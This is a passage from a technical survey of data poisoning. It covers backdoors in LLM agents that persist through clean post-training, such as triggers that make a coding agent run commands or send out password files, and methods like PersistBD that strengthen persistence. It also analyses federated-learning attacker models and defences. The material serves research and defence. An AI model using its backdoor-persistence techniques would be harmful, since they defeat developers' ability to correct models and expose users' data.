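| Reinforcement learning on tasks | Automatic scores, such as whether code passes its tests | Whoever supplies the tasks or the scoring software |

Someone who supplies pretrained weights acts before the developer does any training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Cursor, a coding company that built its Composer 2 model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

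Researchers disagree about how exposed the later stages are. Hu and colleagues treat data used after pretraining as usually private and safe. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, note that developers often get this data from third parties and can't always verify it. Each description fits some developers. In either case, an attacker who reaches only the pretraining data has to plant something that survives all the later stages.

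### Does later clean training remove a backdoor?

Later clean training sometimes removes a backdoor, but developers can't rely on it. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened their backdoor. According to *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors planted during pretraining often survived post-training. One that disrupted the model's output survived even when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned.

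Hu and colleagues tested their command-running backdoor after each stage of clean post-training. For the largest model, with an ordinary file path as the trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate was low straight after pretraining, when the model hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive requests, and rose once clean fine-tuning taught it that format. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore have missed the backdoor.

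In most cases, backdoors also survived better when the poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, as in a note about a software update, than when they showed the behaviour in sample conversations.

Zhan and colleagues started with supplied weights whose backdoor made a coding agent send out a file of passwords and keys. The backdoor worked every time before the developer's training. Clean supervised fine-tuning cut the success rate to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning then left the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so the one-point changes are not meaningful.

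These rates aren't directly comparable with Hu and colleagues', who counted a success if the model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts. Zhan and colleagues allowed one attempt. If every attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, 32 attempts would give

$$1 - 0.92^{32} \approx 93\%$$

The two backdoors may therefore have been closer in strength than the headline figures suggest.

Sanderson and colleagues got the opposite result. They used supervised fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests, and clean preference training reduced its success to nearly zero. Hu and colleagues used preference data from the same public collection, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests. Such training directly opposes Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor but has little to do with running a command when a file path appears. Clean training probably removes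 a backdoor most reliably when it covers the same behaviour, although no experiment here isolates that factor.

An attacker who supplies the weights can prepare for later training. Let $L_b$ be the loss on the backdoor behaviour, $g_b$ its gradient and $g_c$ the gradient from clean data. One clean training step changes the backdoor loss to about

$$L_b(w - \eta g_c) \approx L_b(w) - \eta\,(g_b \cdot g_c)$$

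The clean step also strengthens the backdoor if the product $g_b \cdot g_c$ is positive, meaning the gradients point in broadly the same direction, and weakens it if they point in opposite directions. Zhan and colleagues' method, PersistBD, trains the model before release to strengthen the backdoor and reduce the conflict between the gradients. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the backdoor's success rate from 20% to 74% after fine-tuning and from 20% to 76% after reinforcement learning. The attacker knew what kind of task the developer would train on but didn't have the developer's data.

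### Poisoning two stages

Poisoning two training stages can succeed where poisoning either one alone would fail. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned both the fine-tuning examples and the preference data used to train a reward model, which scores the language model's answers during reinforcement learning. Poisoning 5% of the preference pairs had almost no effect on its own, and the fine-tuning backdoor didn't survive when the preference data was clean. Poisoning both produced a working backdoor in the three largest of the four models tested.

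With DPO, a method that trains directly on preference pairs, poisoning 1.5% of the pairs gave 92.8% success in the smallest model. Poisoning 0.5% of the fine-tuning refusals and 1% of the pairs gave 100% success. These are percentages of different datasets, so the two attacks may have used different numbers of poisoned examples, although Sanderson and colleagues treat their budgets as equal.

They conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it, but their three-stage experiment gives a reason to doubt this. When they put a clean DPO stage between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned reward model, the later poison couldn't bring the backdoor back. The two-stage results show that poisoned preference data can preserve a backdoor, but not that it can revive one after clean training.

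### How often does the server pick a hostile client?

In federated learning, an attacker who controls clients can act only when the server picks one of them. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses two calculations to argue that researchers overestimate how often this happens. Both assume that the server picks ten of 100 clients at random each round.

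They first say that an attacker needs at least 71 compromised clients for a 99% chance that the server picks four or more of them in a round. If $K$ clients are compromised, the chance of picking exactly $x$ of them is

$$P(X = x) = \frac{\binom{K}{x}\binom{100-K}{10-x}}{\binom{100}{10}}$$

where $\binom{a}{b}$ is the number of ways to choose $b$ items from $a$. This is the hypergeometric formula, for draws in which nobody can be picked twice. Adding up the chances for four to ten compromised clients gives 98.9% when $K = 68$ and 99.1% when $K = 69$. The correct answer is therefore 69. The figure of 71 is what one gets if the server can pick the same client more than once in a round.

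The choice of target affects the argument much more than that error does. An attacker who accepts an 84% chance needs only 50 clients. If one hostile client per round is enough, as it can be against plain averaging, 36 clients give a 99% chance.

The second calculation is more misleading. Chen and colleagues say that an attack lasting five rounds has a chance of $0.1^5$, or 0.001%, and call this almost impossible. But $0.1^5$ is the chance that the server picks one particular client in five specified rounds running. An attacker with ten compromised clients needs only one of the ten to be there each time, and it can be a different one in each round. The chance of this in a single round is

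$$1 - \frac{\binom{90}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.67$$

The server draws independently each round, so the chance for all five specified rounds is $0.67^5$, or about 13%. That is more than 13,000 times Chen and colleagues' figure.

| Compromised clients out of 100 | At least one picked in a round | At least one picked in each of five rounds | At least four picked in a round |
|---|---|---|---|
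| 1 | 10% | 0.001% | 0% |
| 10 | 67% | 13% | 0.8% |
| 36 | 99.1% | 95.7% | 52% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 84% |
| 69 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99.1% |

Attackers don't usually need five particular rounds. An attacker with ten compromised clients waits an average of about 20 rounds to get five in a row that each include a hostile client, while an attacker with one waits about 111,000. Chen and colleagues' experiments assume that 1% to 10% of clients are hostile, which covers both cases.

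In a large phone system, how often an attacker can act depends on the average number of compromised phones picked per round. Sun and colleagues suggest that a realistic system might have at least 10 million phones and pick 100 to 1,000 of them each round. Suppose it picks 1,000. If an attacker has poisoned the data on 0.1% of phones, which is Shejwalkar and colleagues' upper limit, the chance of picking at least one of those phones is 63% in a single round and 10% in all of five consecutive rounds. For an attacker who has broken into 0.01% of phones, the chances are 9.5% and 0.0008%, so "almost impossible" is accurate for that attacker if the attack needs consecutive rounds.

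### Why experiments fix the number of attackers

Many experiments avoid the randomness of client selection by putting a set number of hostile clients in every round, or one at regular intervals. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) explains that this reduces the variation between runs and makes methods easier to compare. Otherwise, one attack might look better than another just because the server picked its hostile clients more often.

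Fixing the number of hostile clients per round can be a reasonable approximation if it matches the share of clients that the attacker controls. Sun and colleagues had a server pick 30 of 3,383 clients per round. They compared random selection when 3.3% of clients were compromised to having exactly one hostile client in every round, and random selection when 0.33% were compromised to having one hostile client every ten rounds. The attacks behaved similarly under both methods, though fixed participation made them slightly more effective.

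An experiment can let the attacker act far too often if hostile clients make up a larger share of each round than of the whole population. In a system that picks 100 phones from 10 million each round, an attacker needs 100,000 compromised phones to average one per round. An attacker with 1,000 phones, or 0.01% of the total, would have one picked about once every 100 rounds, so an experiment with one hostile client in every round would let this attacker act 100 times as often.

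Fixed participation removes the attack-free rounds in which honest training can undo an attack, even when the average share of compromised clients is the same as under random selection. If ten of 100 clients are compromised and the server picks ten at random, it picks an average of one compromised client per round, but about a third of rounds have none. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) tests both a "random" and a "persistent" attack, and states that the persistent version assumes enough compromised clients that the server always picks some. With 100 clients and ten picked per round, the attacker would need to compromise 91 to guarantee this.

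Some experiments instead limit how many rounds the attacker can join. In *Neurotoxin* (2022), the attacker takes part in as few as 40 rounds, with one device each time, while the server may receive 22,000 updates during training. An attacker who controlled 0.18% of clients would also expect to take part 40 times, but at random intervals averaging 55 rounds.

In one image-classification test in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022), the attacker took part in 100 rounds chosen at random from the first 500. A standard backdoor worked about 25% of the time after the attack ended, compared with about 65% for one designed to account for other users' later updates. Irregular access can therefore hinder an attacker less if they plan for it.

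Fixed participation can also make an attacker look too weak. Suppose 30 of 100 clients are hostile, and each round the server selects ten clients and averages their values after discarding the three highest and three lowest. If exactly three hostile clients take part in every round, the server always discards their extreme values. Under random selection, the server picks four or more hostile clients in 35% of rounds, and if four send the same huge value, one copy stays in the average.

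In federated systems of organisations such as hospitals, the server normally uses every client in every round, so it is accurate to assume fixed participation. Random client selection limits an attacker only if the server is honest. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out that someone who controls the server could favour compromised devices or simulate many fake ones.

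## When is one attacker stronger than another?

Attackers differ along five axes, and an attacker who is ahead on one may be behind on another. Researchers often call one attacker "stronger" than another, which has a clear meaning when that attacker is at least level on every axis. For a fixed goal, attacker B dominates attacker A if B can do everything A can do and knows at least as much.

### What follows from dominance

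An attacker follows a strategy, which is a rule for choosing actions on the basis of what the attacker knows. Let $S_A$ and $S_B$ be the sets of strategies open to A and B. If B dominates A, then $S_B$ contains all of $S_A$, because B can ignore any extra knowledge and leave any extra powers unused. If $v(s)$ is the damage that strategy $s$ does to a given system, then

$$\max_{s \in S_A} v(s) \le \max_{s \in S_B} v(s)$$

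A guarantee against B therefore holds against A. If B can't lower a model's accuracy by more than two points, neither can A. Any attack that succeeds with A's powers also succeeds with B's, since B can carry out the same attack.

A defence that works against a weaker attacker can fail against a stronger one. For example, the median of five updates withstands one hostile client but not three. Likewise, an attacker with one client can't do everything that an attacker with three can.

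People who prove guarantees often rely on dominance. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) assumes an attacker who knows the architecture, the starting weights, the data and the training order. Hardly any real attacker knows all this, but a guarantee against one who does also covers everyone who knows less and can change no more. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) also assumes full knowledge but holds the training order fixed, so its threat model excludes anyone who can reorder the data, even if they add no poison.

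The inequality compares two attackers who face the same system. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) tested fake clients against a trimmed mean that discards one value from each end for every fake client in the round. An attacker with more fake clients therefore faces a stricter filter, so the inequality doesn't apply.

One attacker can dominate another without doing more damage. For example, an attacker who has seen the training set dominates one who hasn't, but a developer with enough data can remove nearly all of that advantage by training on a random subsample.

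### Ordering attackers who change data

*Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) defines several attackers, each with a budget of $b$ examples. One can replace up to $b$ examples, another can relabel up to $b$, a third can add up to $b$, and a fourth can remove up to $b$. A fifth can remove up to $b$ and then add up to $b$.

The attacker who can both remove and add examples dominates the other four, because replacing an example means removing one and adding another, and relabelling an example means replacing it with a copy that has a different label. The attacker who replaces examples therefore also dominates the one who relabels them. Replacing, adding and removing can't be ranked against each other, because replacing keeps the training set the same size, adding enlarges it and removing shrinks it.

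Two attackers' budgets can be the same number but allow different changes to the training data. Wang and Feizi describe a common threat model that limits the total number of insertions and removals. Replacing an example uses one of each, so a budget of 250 allows 250 additions but only 125 replacements. An attacker with this budget therefore doesn't dominate one who can replace 250 examples.

### Ten clients' updates or a thousand clients' data?

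Many attackers can't be ranked against each other. Suppose a federated system has 10,000 clients, all of which take part in every round. One attacker can set the updates of ten clients, and another can alter the data on 1,000 clients.

If the server takes a plain average, an attacker who controls ten clients can set the result to any value. An attacker who can only poison the clients' data is limited by how far false data can shift each client's update. If that limit is two standard deviations, poisoning a tenth of the clients moves the average by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

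If the server takes the median, the order reverses and the data poisoner does more damage. If the honest updates follow a bell curve, ten hostile clients that all send huge values move the median by about 0.001 standard deviations. A thousand poisoned clients can move it by about 0.14, roughly a hundred times as far, as long as their updates all lie above that point, even if none are extreme.

Adding two more attackers gives a small partial order, an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked. The table assumes that the ten clients are among the 1,000 and that all four attackers have the same knowledge and can act equally often.

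| Attacker | Dominates | Can't be ranked against |
|---|---|---|
| Alters data on 10 clients | None of the others | – |
| Sets updates of 10 clients | Data on 10 | Data on 1,000 |
| Alters data on 1,000 clients | Data on 10 | Updates of 10 |
| Sets updates of 1,000 clients | All three others | – |

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) calls model poisoning "strictly stronger" than data poisoning. This is true when both attackers control the same clients, except in special systems where false data eventually achieves as much. But deeper access usually takes more resources per client, so a real attacker often has to choose between controlling a few clients fully and many clients partly.

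### Eight threat models, of which two survive

Shejwalkar and colleagues make this choice in their threat models. They consider eight combinations of access, knowledge and timing, all for an untargeted attacker who knows only the compromised clients' data, and keep two of them.

| Access | Knowledge of the model | Timing | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | No-box | Once | Kept |
| Data | No-box | Repeated | Dropped: the attacker can't see the model, so has nothing to adapt to |
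| Data | White-box | Once | Dropped: this attacker could poison updates repeatedly instead |
| Data | White-box | Repeated | Dropped: this attacker could poison updates instead |
| Updates | No-box | Once | Dropped: control of updates brings a view of the model |
| Updates | No-box | Repeated | Dropped for the same reason |
| Updates | White-box | Once | Dropped: this attacker could act repeatedly |
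| Updates | White-box | Repeated | Kept |

Access and knowledge are linked in these systems because an attacker has to break into a phone to see the model it is helping to train, and can then change the updates too. The phone's keyboard uses a separate model, so typing on it reveals nothing about the one being trained.

The grid drops three of the combinations because the attacker would have a better option. This is a prediction about what attackers will choose, and it assumes that reading the model requires the same break-in as changing updates, which isn't always true. An attacker could run a few fake clients to receive the model, then use what they learn to poison data on many other people's phones. This would be white-box, repeated data poisoning, one of the combinations the grid drops. Bouaziz and colleagues study much the same combination outside the phone setting. Their data poisoner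 knows the current weights and the aggregation rule and acts at every step, but can't see the honest examples in each batch.

The argument for ruling out repeated no-box data poisoning is also incomplete, because the grid combines repeating an attack and adapting it into one property. An attacker who can't see the model can still add new false data every week, or wait until late in training to add it.

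The five axes are separate, but an attacker's position on one often restricts its position on the others. An attacker who acts repeatedly can also gain knowledge, by seeing in each new version of the model what the last attack achieved. Attackers who coordinate can gain knowledge too. In the attacks on finished models that Duddu and colleagues studied, one attacker could learn what another needed. A list of every combination of values will include some attackers who can't exist and others who would have no reason to stay within the limits listed for them.

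### What compromised clients cost

Shejwalkar and colleagues' practical limits, 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, don't settle which of the two surviving attackers does more damage. In the introduction to their paper, model poisoning does more on all three tasks when the server uses plain averaging:

| Task | Points lost to data poisoning of 0.1% of clients | Points lost to model poisoning of 0.01% of clients |
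|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Photographs | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Customers' purchases | 0.1 | 9.0 |

However, their results section reports losses on handwritten characters of about 5 points from data poisoning and 2 from model poisoning, which reverses the order. With the robust rules they tested, the model lost no more than about one point to either attacker.

The 0.01% limit rests on an argument about cost. Instead of buying phones at $25 each, an attacker could rent access to a botnet (a network of hacked devices) or build one by hacking a popular app. The attacker then has to evade antivirus software and Android's checks for tampered devices, and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the real app changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that people with these skills could make money more directly from bank fraud or ransomware. Those alternatives wouldn't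 deter a company that wants to make a competitor's product slightly worse, a motive they also mention.

A larger problem is that the percentage of phones an attacker can afford depends on the size of the system. The $2.5 million that would buy 0.01% of Gboard's phones would buy 1% of the phones in a system with 10 million clients. In a system with 100,000 clients, 0.01% is ten phones, which cost $250. Shejwalkar and colleagues apply the 0.01% limit to systems with from a thousand to ten billion clients, but 0.01% of a thousand clients is less than one client. The limit is plausible for Gboard, but smaller systems need one based on their own size.

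Criminals also don't have to buy the devices. Krebs on Security (2026) describes Kimwolf, malware that had infected an estimated two million systems. Many were unofficial Android TV boxes that their owners had bought for $40 to $400. Most of these devices wouldn't be running any particular federated app. If 1% were, as Mozaffari and colleagues assume for hacked cameras and routers, the botnet would include 20,000 usable clients. That is 0.002% of a billion clients, well within the 0.01% limit, but 0.2% of 10 million, which is 20 times the limit.

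### Fake accounts and insiders

Fake clients are much cheaper than hacked ones, but they can still do damage. With 10% fake clients, Cao and Gong's attack cut accuracy on the purchases task by 32%, even when the server used a trimmed mean as its defence.

An attacker may also have to pay for phone-number verification. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* puts the average price per verification in the year to July 2025 at $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan. At the US price, verifying 100,000 accounts would cost $26,000, about a hundredth of the cost of 100,000 phones. The real cost would be higher, because some verifications fail and a verified account may still fail an app's checks on the device.

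Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator keeps fake accounts out, and say that a company with millions of them should fix its checks before it uses federated learning. This assumption is reasonable for Google. Mozaffari and colleagues agree that fake accounts can't get into apps like Gboard on a large scale, but think that apps built on less secure third-party software may be vulnerable.

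They also estimated what each kind of attacker would pay. They priced a hacked device at $1 and assumed that one in 100 has the app and real user data, so a genuine client costs $100 and a fake one costs $1. A hybrid attacker hacks a few genuine clients and trains an image generator on their photographs. The generator supplies realistic data for many fake clients, which the attacker uses to work out how large a false update can be. The table shows the results for a photograph classifier with ten classes, a server that uses the median, and 20% hostile clients:

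| Genuine clients hacked | Fake clients | Cost | Model's best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 251 | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 | 249 | $250 | 13.3% |
| 3 | 247 | $300 | 11.7% |
| 5 | 244 | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 | 0 | $20,000 | 10.6% |

Random guessing would score 10% on this ten-class task. Compromising three genuine clients had nearly the same effect as compromising 200, at about a seventieth of the cost. Even one client was enough for most of the effect, although its data included only one picture of an aeroplane and none from three of the classes. The cost of hacking clients one by one is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a damaging attack, at least where fake clients can join.

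Cao and Gong also object that, even if fake clients can't join, a single hacked client can ruin a model trained with plain averaging if the server picks it near the end of training. An attacker with 0.01% of clients has a 9.5% chance of getting at least one into the last round if the server picks 1,000. Shejwalkar and colleagues' results don't reflect such a late collapse, because they score an attack by the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. An operator could avoid the damage by testing every version and keeping the best one, but that requires good test data, and they argue elsewhere that operators often lack a reliable benchmark.

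Insiders don't fit the cost argument either, because their employer has already given them access. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), ByteDance, TikTok's owner, sought 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) from a former intern, alleging that the intern had tampered with a model-training project's code over two months because of a grievance about resource allocation. ByteDance said the interference affected a research project but no official ones. Fortune (2024) reported social media claims of damage as high as $10 million.

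The ByteDance case bears more directly on Shejwalkar and colleagues' view that model poisoning is unlikely between organisations such as banks than on their estimate of how many phones an attacker could hack. They think it unlikely partly because it would mean breaking a contract or risking prosecution, but if ByteDance's account is true, those risks may not deter an aggrieved employee. The case didn't involve federated learning, and the allegations don't show that anyone could hack more phones than they suppose. They accept that an insider at an app company might reach more than 10% of clients, but say that such a person could probably control the server as well, which is outside the usual threat model, though a developer still has to defend against it.

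### Comparing attacks is not comparing attackers

The fake-only attacker in Mozaffari and colleagues' table used a different attack from the others, so the 32.8% may understate what fake clients can do. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) describes PoisonedFL, an attack for fake clients. The attacker sees only the shared model and has no genuine data or knowledge of the defence. When the server used a defence, PoisonedFL usually did more damage than older attacks whose operators could see every honest client's model. In the remaining cases, both PoisonedFL and some older attacks reduced the model to random guessing.

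The older attacks were weaker because they kept changing direction, and opposite changes to the same weight in successive rounds largely cancel out. In a test on handwritten digits, more than 35% of the values in MPAF's updates changed sign from one round to the next. For an attack called Fang, the figure rose above 40% later in training. PoisonedFL picks a random direction for each of the model's weights at the start and pushes that way in every round.

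An attacker who can see every honest model can also run PoisonedFL, so they can do at least as well as an attacker who knows less. The experiment shows that the older attacks made poor use of what their operators knew, not that knowing less makes an attacker stronger. An experiment can prove that an attacker can do a certain amount of damage, but a weak result may only mean that nobody has found that attacker's best attack.

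### A bigger budget doesn't mean more poison

The same reasoning applies to the poison budget, which is a maximum. An attacker with a larger budget can do everything that one with a smaller budget can, including using less poison. If $v(q)$ is the damage from using $q$ poisoned examples, an attacker with budget $b$ can achieve

$$V(b) = \max_{q \le b} v(q)$$

Suppose 10 poisoned examples lower a model's accuracy by three points, 25 lower it by one, and 100 have no effect because a filter catches them all. Then $v$, the damage from using exactly a given number of examples, falls as that number rises from 10 to 100. But $V$, the most damage an attacker can do with up to that number, doesn't fall, because an attacker who can supply 100 examples will supply only 10 and still lower accuracy by three points.

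The right amount of poisoned data depends on the defence. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested Multi-Krum, which averages the updates that lie closest to their neighbours, on a handwriting task where honest clients had about 24 examples each. Multi-Krum discarded most of the hostile clients' updates when each client trained on slightly more mislabelled examples than that, and accepted most of them only when each used about 10. Against plain averaging, more mislabelled data did more damage, and the hostile clients used 20,000 examples each. An attacker who doesn't know the defence may therefore have to find the right amount by trial. PoisonedFL does this by checking whether the model has moved in the attacker's chosen direction and shrinking its updates if it hasn't.

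Suciu and colleagues give other reasons for an attacker to limit the number of poisoned examples. Poisoned examples can be expensive to deliver, for instance when a network of bots must post tweets, and a large number can arouse suspicion. But their attack also sets a minimum number, because the developer may discard some before training.

Experiments often vary the amount of poison and label the axis "attacker strength". If the attack succeeds less often as the amount rises, the larger amount was a bad choice for that attack, and the defence hasn't become safer against attackers with larger budgets. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment with number lists, the backdoor worked when 30% of the training set was poisoned and failed when all of it was. An attacker who controlled the whole set could still succeed by leaving 70% of it clean.

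A group of attackers is sure to be at least as strong as each of its members only if someone can tell the others to do nothing. Adding a second, independent attacker therefore differs from enlarging one attacker's budget, which that attacker can leave partly unused. For example, one "dictator" client can take over a shared model, but five acting independently prevent one another from doing so.

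## What does each kind of defence assume about the attacker?

A guarantee against one attacker also covers any attacker who is no more capable on any axis, but no others. A developer therefore needs to know which attacker a defence was designed to stop before relying on it. A defence may also require the defender to know how many clients are hostile, see every client's update or have some unpoisoned data.

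### Krum

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, keeps one client's update and discards the rest. Suppose $n$ clients send updates $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and at most $m$ of the clients are hostile. The server gives each update a score, which is the sum of its squared distances to its $n-m-2$ nearest neighbours:

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of those neighbours. The server then uses the update with the lowest score.

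With seven clients, two of them hostile, each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its three nearest neighbours. If the honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5, and both hostile clients send 40, the rule chooses 1.0, which has the lowest score at 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09. Each 40 has the other 40 as its nearest neighbour, but its next two are distant honest updates, so its score is nearly 3,000.

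Counting only near neighbours prevents an attack that needs two hostile clients. Suppose the server instead picked the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One hostile client could send 54.4 and the other 10. The average of the seven numbers would then be 10, and because the average minimises total squared distance, the server would pick 10. Under Krum, the 10 scores about 229, which is too high to be selected.

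Blanchard and colleagues' proof has two conditions. One is $2m + 2 < n$, which allows two hostile clients out of seven or 48 out of 100. The other requires honest updates to agree closely:

$$\eta(n,m)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert$$

In this formula, $g$ is the true gradient, $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance between $g$ and an honest update, and $\eta$ depends on $n$ and $m$. For 100 clients with 20 hostile, $\eta$ is about 36, so the typical distance must be less than about 1/36 of the length of $g$. Gradients shrink as training converges, so this condition eventually fails unless the clients use larger batches to reduce the noise.

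The proof assumes a strong attacker whose clients know the aggregation rule and everyone else's updates, and collude freely. But it also assumes that the server is honest and that all honest clients draw their examples from the same distribution, which is not true of phones with different owners. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules on small photographs spread unevenly over 1,000 clients. Without any attack, plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy and Krum only 46.9%.

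Multi-Krum, which repeats Krum's selection on the remaining updates and averages those it picks, reached 86.2% in the same comparison. Engineers preferred it to Krum for years, although nobody had proved it robust. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, with bounds never worse than Krum's.

### Median and trimmed mean

Krum accepts or rejects a client's update as a whole, so it fails against an attacker who can corrupt a few numbers in every client's update, for instance in transit. Suppose the correct update is (1, 1, 1) and the server receives (99, 1, 1), (1, 99, 1) and (1, 1, 99). Krum can only return one of these three, all of which are wrong, whereas the coordinate-wise median is (1, 1, 1). *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that no rule that returns one of the submitted updates can withstand this kind of corruption.

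Yin and colleagues assume, for both the median and the trimmed mean, that hostile machines know all the data and the algorithm and can work together. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean requires the server to know an upper limit on the share of hostile machines. If the server trims 10% of the values at each end and 15% of the machines are hostile, the guarantee no longer holds. Trimming 40% to be safe loosens the error bound, which grows with the share trimmed whether or not anyone attacks.

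The median needs no such estimate, and it tolerates less regular data. Its proof assumes only a limit on how lopsided honest gradients can be, while the proof for the trimmed mean assumes that extreme gradients are very rare. However, the median's proof covers hostile shares only up to one half minus an allowance for chance, which grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the number of machines. For a model with a million parameters, the proof allows for hostile machines only if there are more than four million machines in total. The theorem therefore guarantees little for large neural networks, even if the median often works well for them.

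The number of parameters also matters under weaker assumptions. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) assumes only that honest gradients have limited variance in every direction. If $\alpha$ is the hostile share and $d$ is the number of parameters, the error of both rules can be on the order of $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha d}$, while more elaborate estimators achieve $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha}$. With a million parameters, the difference is a factor of 1,000.

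### Norm bounding

Norm bounding leaves the direction of an update alone and limits its length. The server picks a threshold $\tau$ and replaces each update $u$ with

$$u \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert u \rVert}\right)$$

It then averages the results. If $m$ of $n$ clients are hostile, they can contribute at most $m\tau/n$ to the average.

Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the threshold and stays just within it. They also assume that the attacker has some data resembling the honest clients' and that hostile clients in the same round can divide the attack between them. In their test on handwritten digits, the server picked 30 clients per round, one of them hostile. A threshold of 3 limited that client's contribution to about 0.1 and stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy. Most honest updates were shorter than 2, so the threshold rarely affected them. A threshold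 of 5 was too loose on its own, but it worked when a little random noise was added to the result.

Norm bounding doesn't require the server to know how many clients are hostile, but the protection weakens as their number rises. Shejwalkar and colleagues list its theoretical robustness as "not established". The limit applies to each round separately, so an attacker who contributes 0.1 in the same direction for 100 rounds contributes 10 in total, unless honest updates counteract it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who plans over several rounds might do better than the ones they tested.

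### Filtering suspicious examples

When a developer trains on one central dataset, there are no client updates to compare, so many defences look for poisoned examples and remove them. *De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reviews several of these defences and describes what each requires.

TRIM protects regression models, which predict numbers. It fits a model to part of the data, keeps the examples with the smallest errors, fits the model again and repeats. The defender has to know what share of the data is poisoned to decide how many examples to keep, but the attacker controls that share. Deep-kNN removes an example if most of its nearest neighbours have a different label, and it assumes the defender has the true labels for comparison. This works against isolated poisoned examples, but an attacker can evade it by adding a tight cluster of examples with the same wrong label, so that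 they are one another's neighbours. Sever looks for examples with unusual gradients and assumes clean gradients are regular enough for the poison to stand out.

De-Pois needs a small set of trusted examples. It trains a generator to produce similar data, then uses the enlarged set to build a "mimic" of the model that clean training would have produced. It flags any example for which the mimic's output falls below a cut-off. The method doesn't depend on the type of attack, and it detected four types with an average accuracy above 90%. Its threat model includes attackers who know everything about the victim's data and model and attackers who have only data similar to the victim's, but it doesn't specify whether they know about the filter.

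That omission matters because a filter works only if poisoned examples differ from clean ones in the property it checks. The StingRay attack got all its poisoned examples past RONI by running a similar check on them first.

### Trusted data in federated learning

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, argue that a server that merely compares clients with one another has no reason to trust any of them. Their server collects a small clean "root" dataset and computes its own update $u_0$ from it in every round. It gives client $i$ the weight

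$$t_i = \max\big(0, \cos(u_i, u_0)\big)$$

so an update that points away from the server's gets no weight. It then rescales every update to the length of $u_0$ and takes the weighted average.

Suppose the server's update is (1, 0). An honest client sends (4, 3), and two hostile clients send (−50, 0) and (30, −40). Their weights are 0.8, 0 and 0.6. After rescaling, the honest update is (0.8, 0.6) and the remaining hostile one is (0.6, −0.8), and their weighted average is about (0.71, 0). Rescaling removes the effect of the hostile update's size, but that update still cancels the honest client's entire contribution to the second coordinate.

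Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust against colluding attackers who optimise their attack using knowledge of the aggregation rule, the root dataset's update and every client's data. With 60% of clients hostile, a digit classifier still had an error rate of 4%, the same as plain averaging without an attack. FLTrust doesn't require the server to know how many clients are hostile.

Their theorem covers any number of hostile clients, under assumptions that include a strongly convex loss and root data from the same distribution as the clients'. Its error bound shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$, where $|D_0|$ is the size of the root dataset, and doesn't include the clients' data. A server that trained on the root dataset alone could expect an error of the same order. The theorem therefore limits the damage hostile clients can do, but it doesn't show that honest clients help.

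The root dataset has to be clean, though about 100 examples can be enough. Google, for instance, creates one by having employees type on Gboard. The threat model excludes attackers who can corrupt the root dataset.

### Certificates from votes

A certified defence proves that a particular answer can't change while the attack stays within a stated budget. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, get such a proof by training many models on separate pieces of the data:

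1. Compute a number, called a hash, from the contents of each training example, and use it to assign the example to one of the pieces.
2. Train one model on each piece.
3. Let the models vote on each new input and return the class with the most votes.

Inserting or deleting one example changes only one piece, so it affects at most one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up $v_2$, the answer is therefore safe against $k$ insertions or deletions as long as

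$$k \le \left\lfloor \frac{v_1 - v_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

This assumes that a tie goes to the winner. If it goes to the runner-up, the gap has to be one vote larger.

Suppose 30 of 50 models vote "dog", 15 vote "cat" and five vote for other classes. The gap is 15, so $k$ is 7. After seven changes the vote could be 23 to 22, and an eighth could make "cat" win. Replacing or relabelling an example counts as two changes, so the same certificate covers only three replacements.

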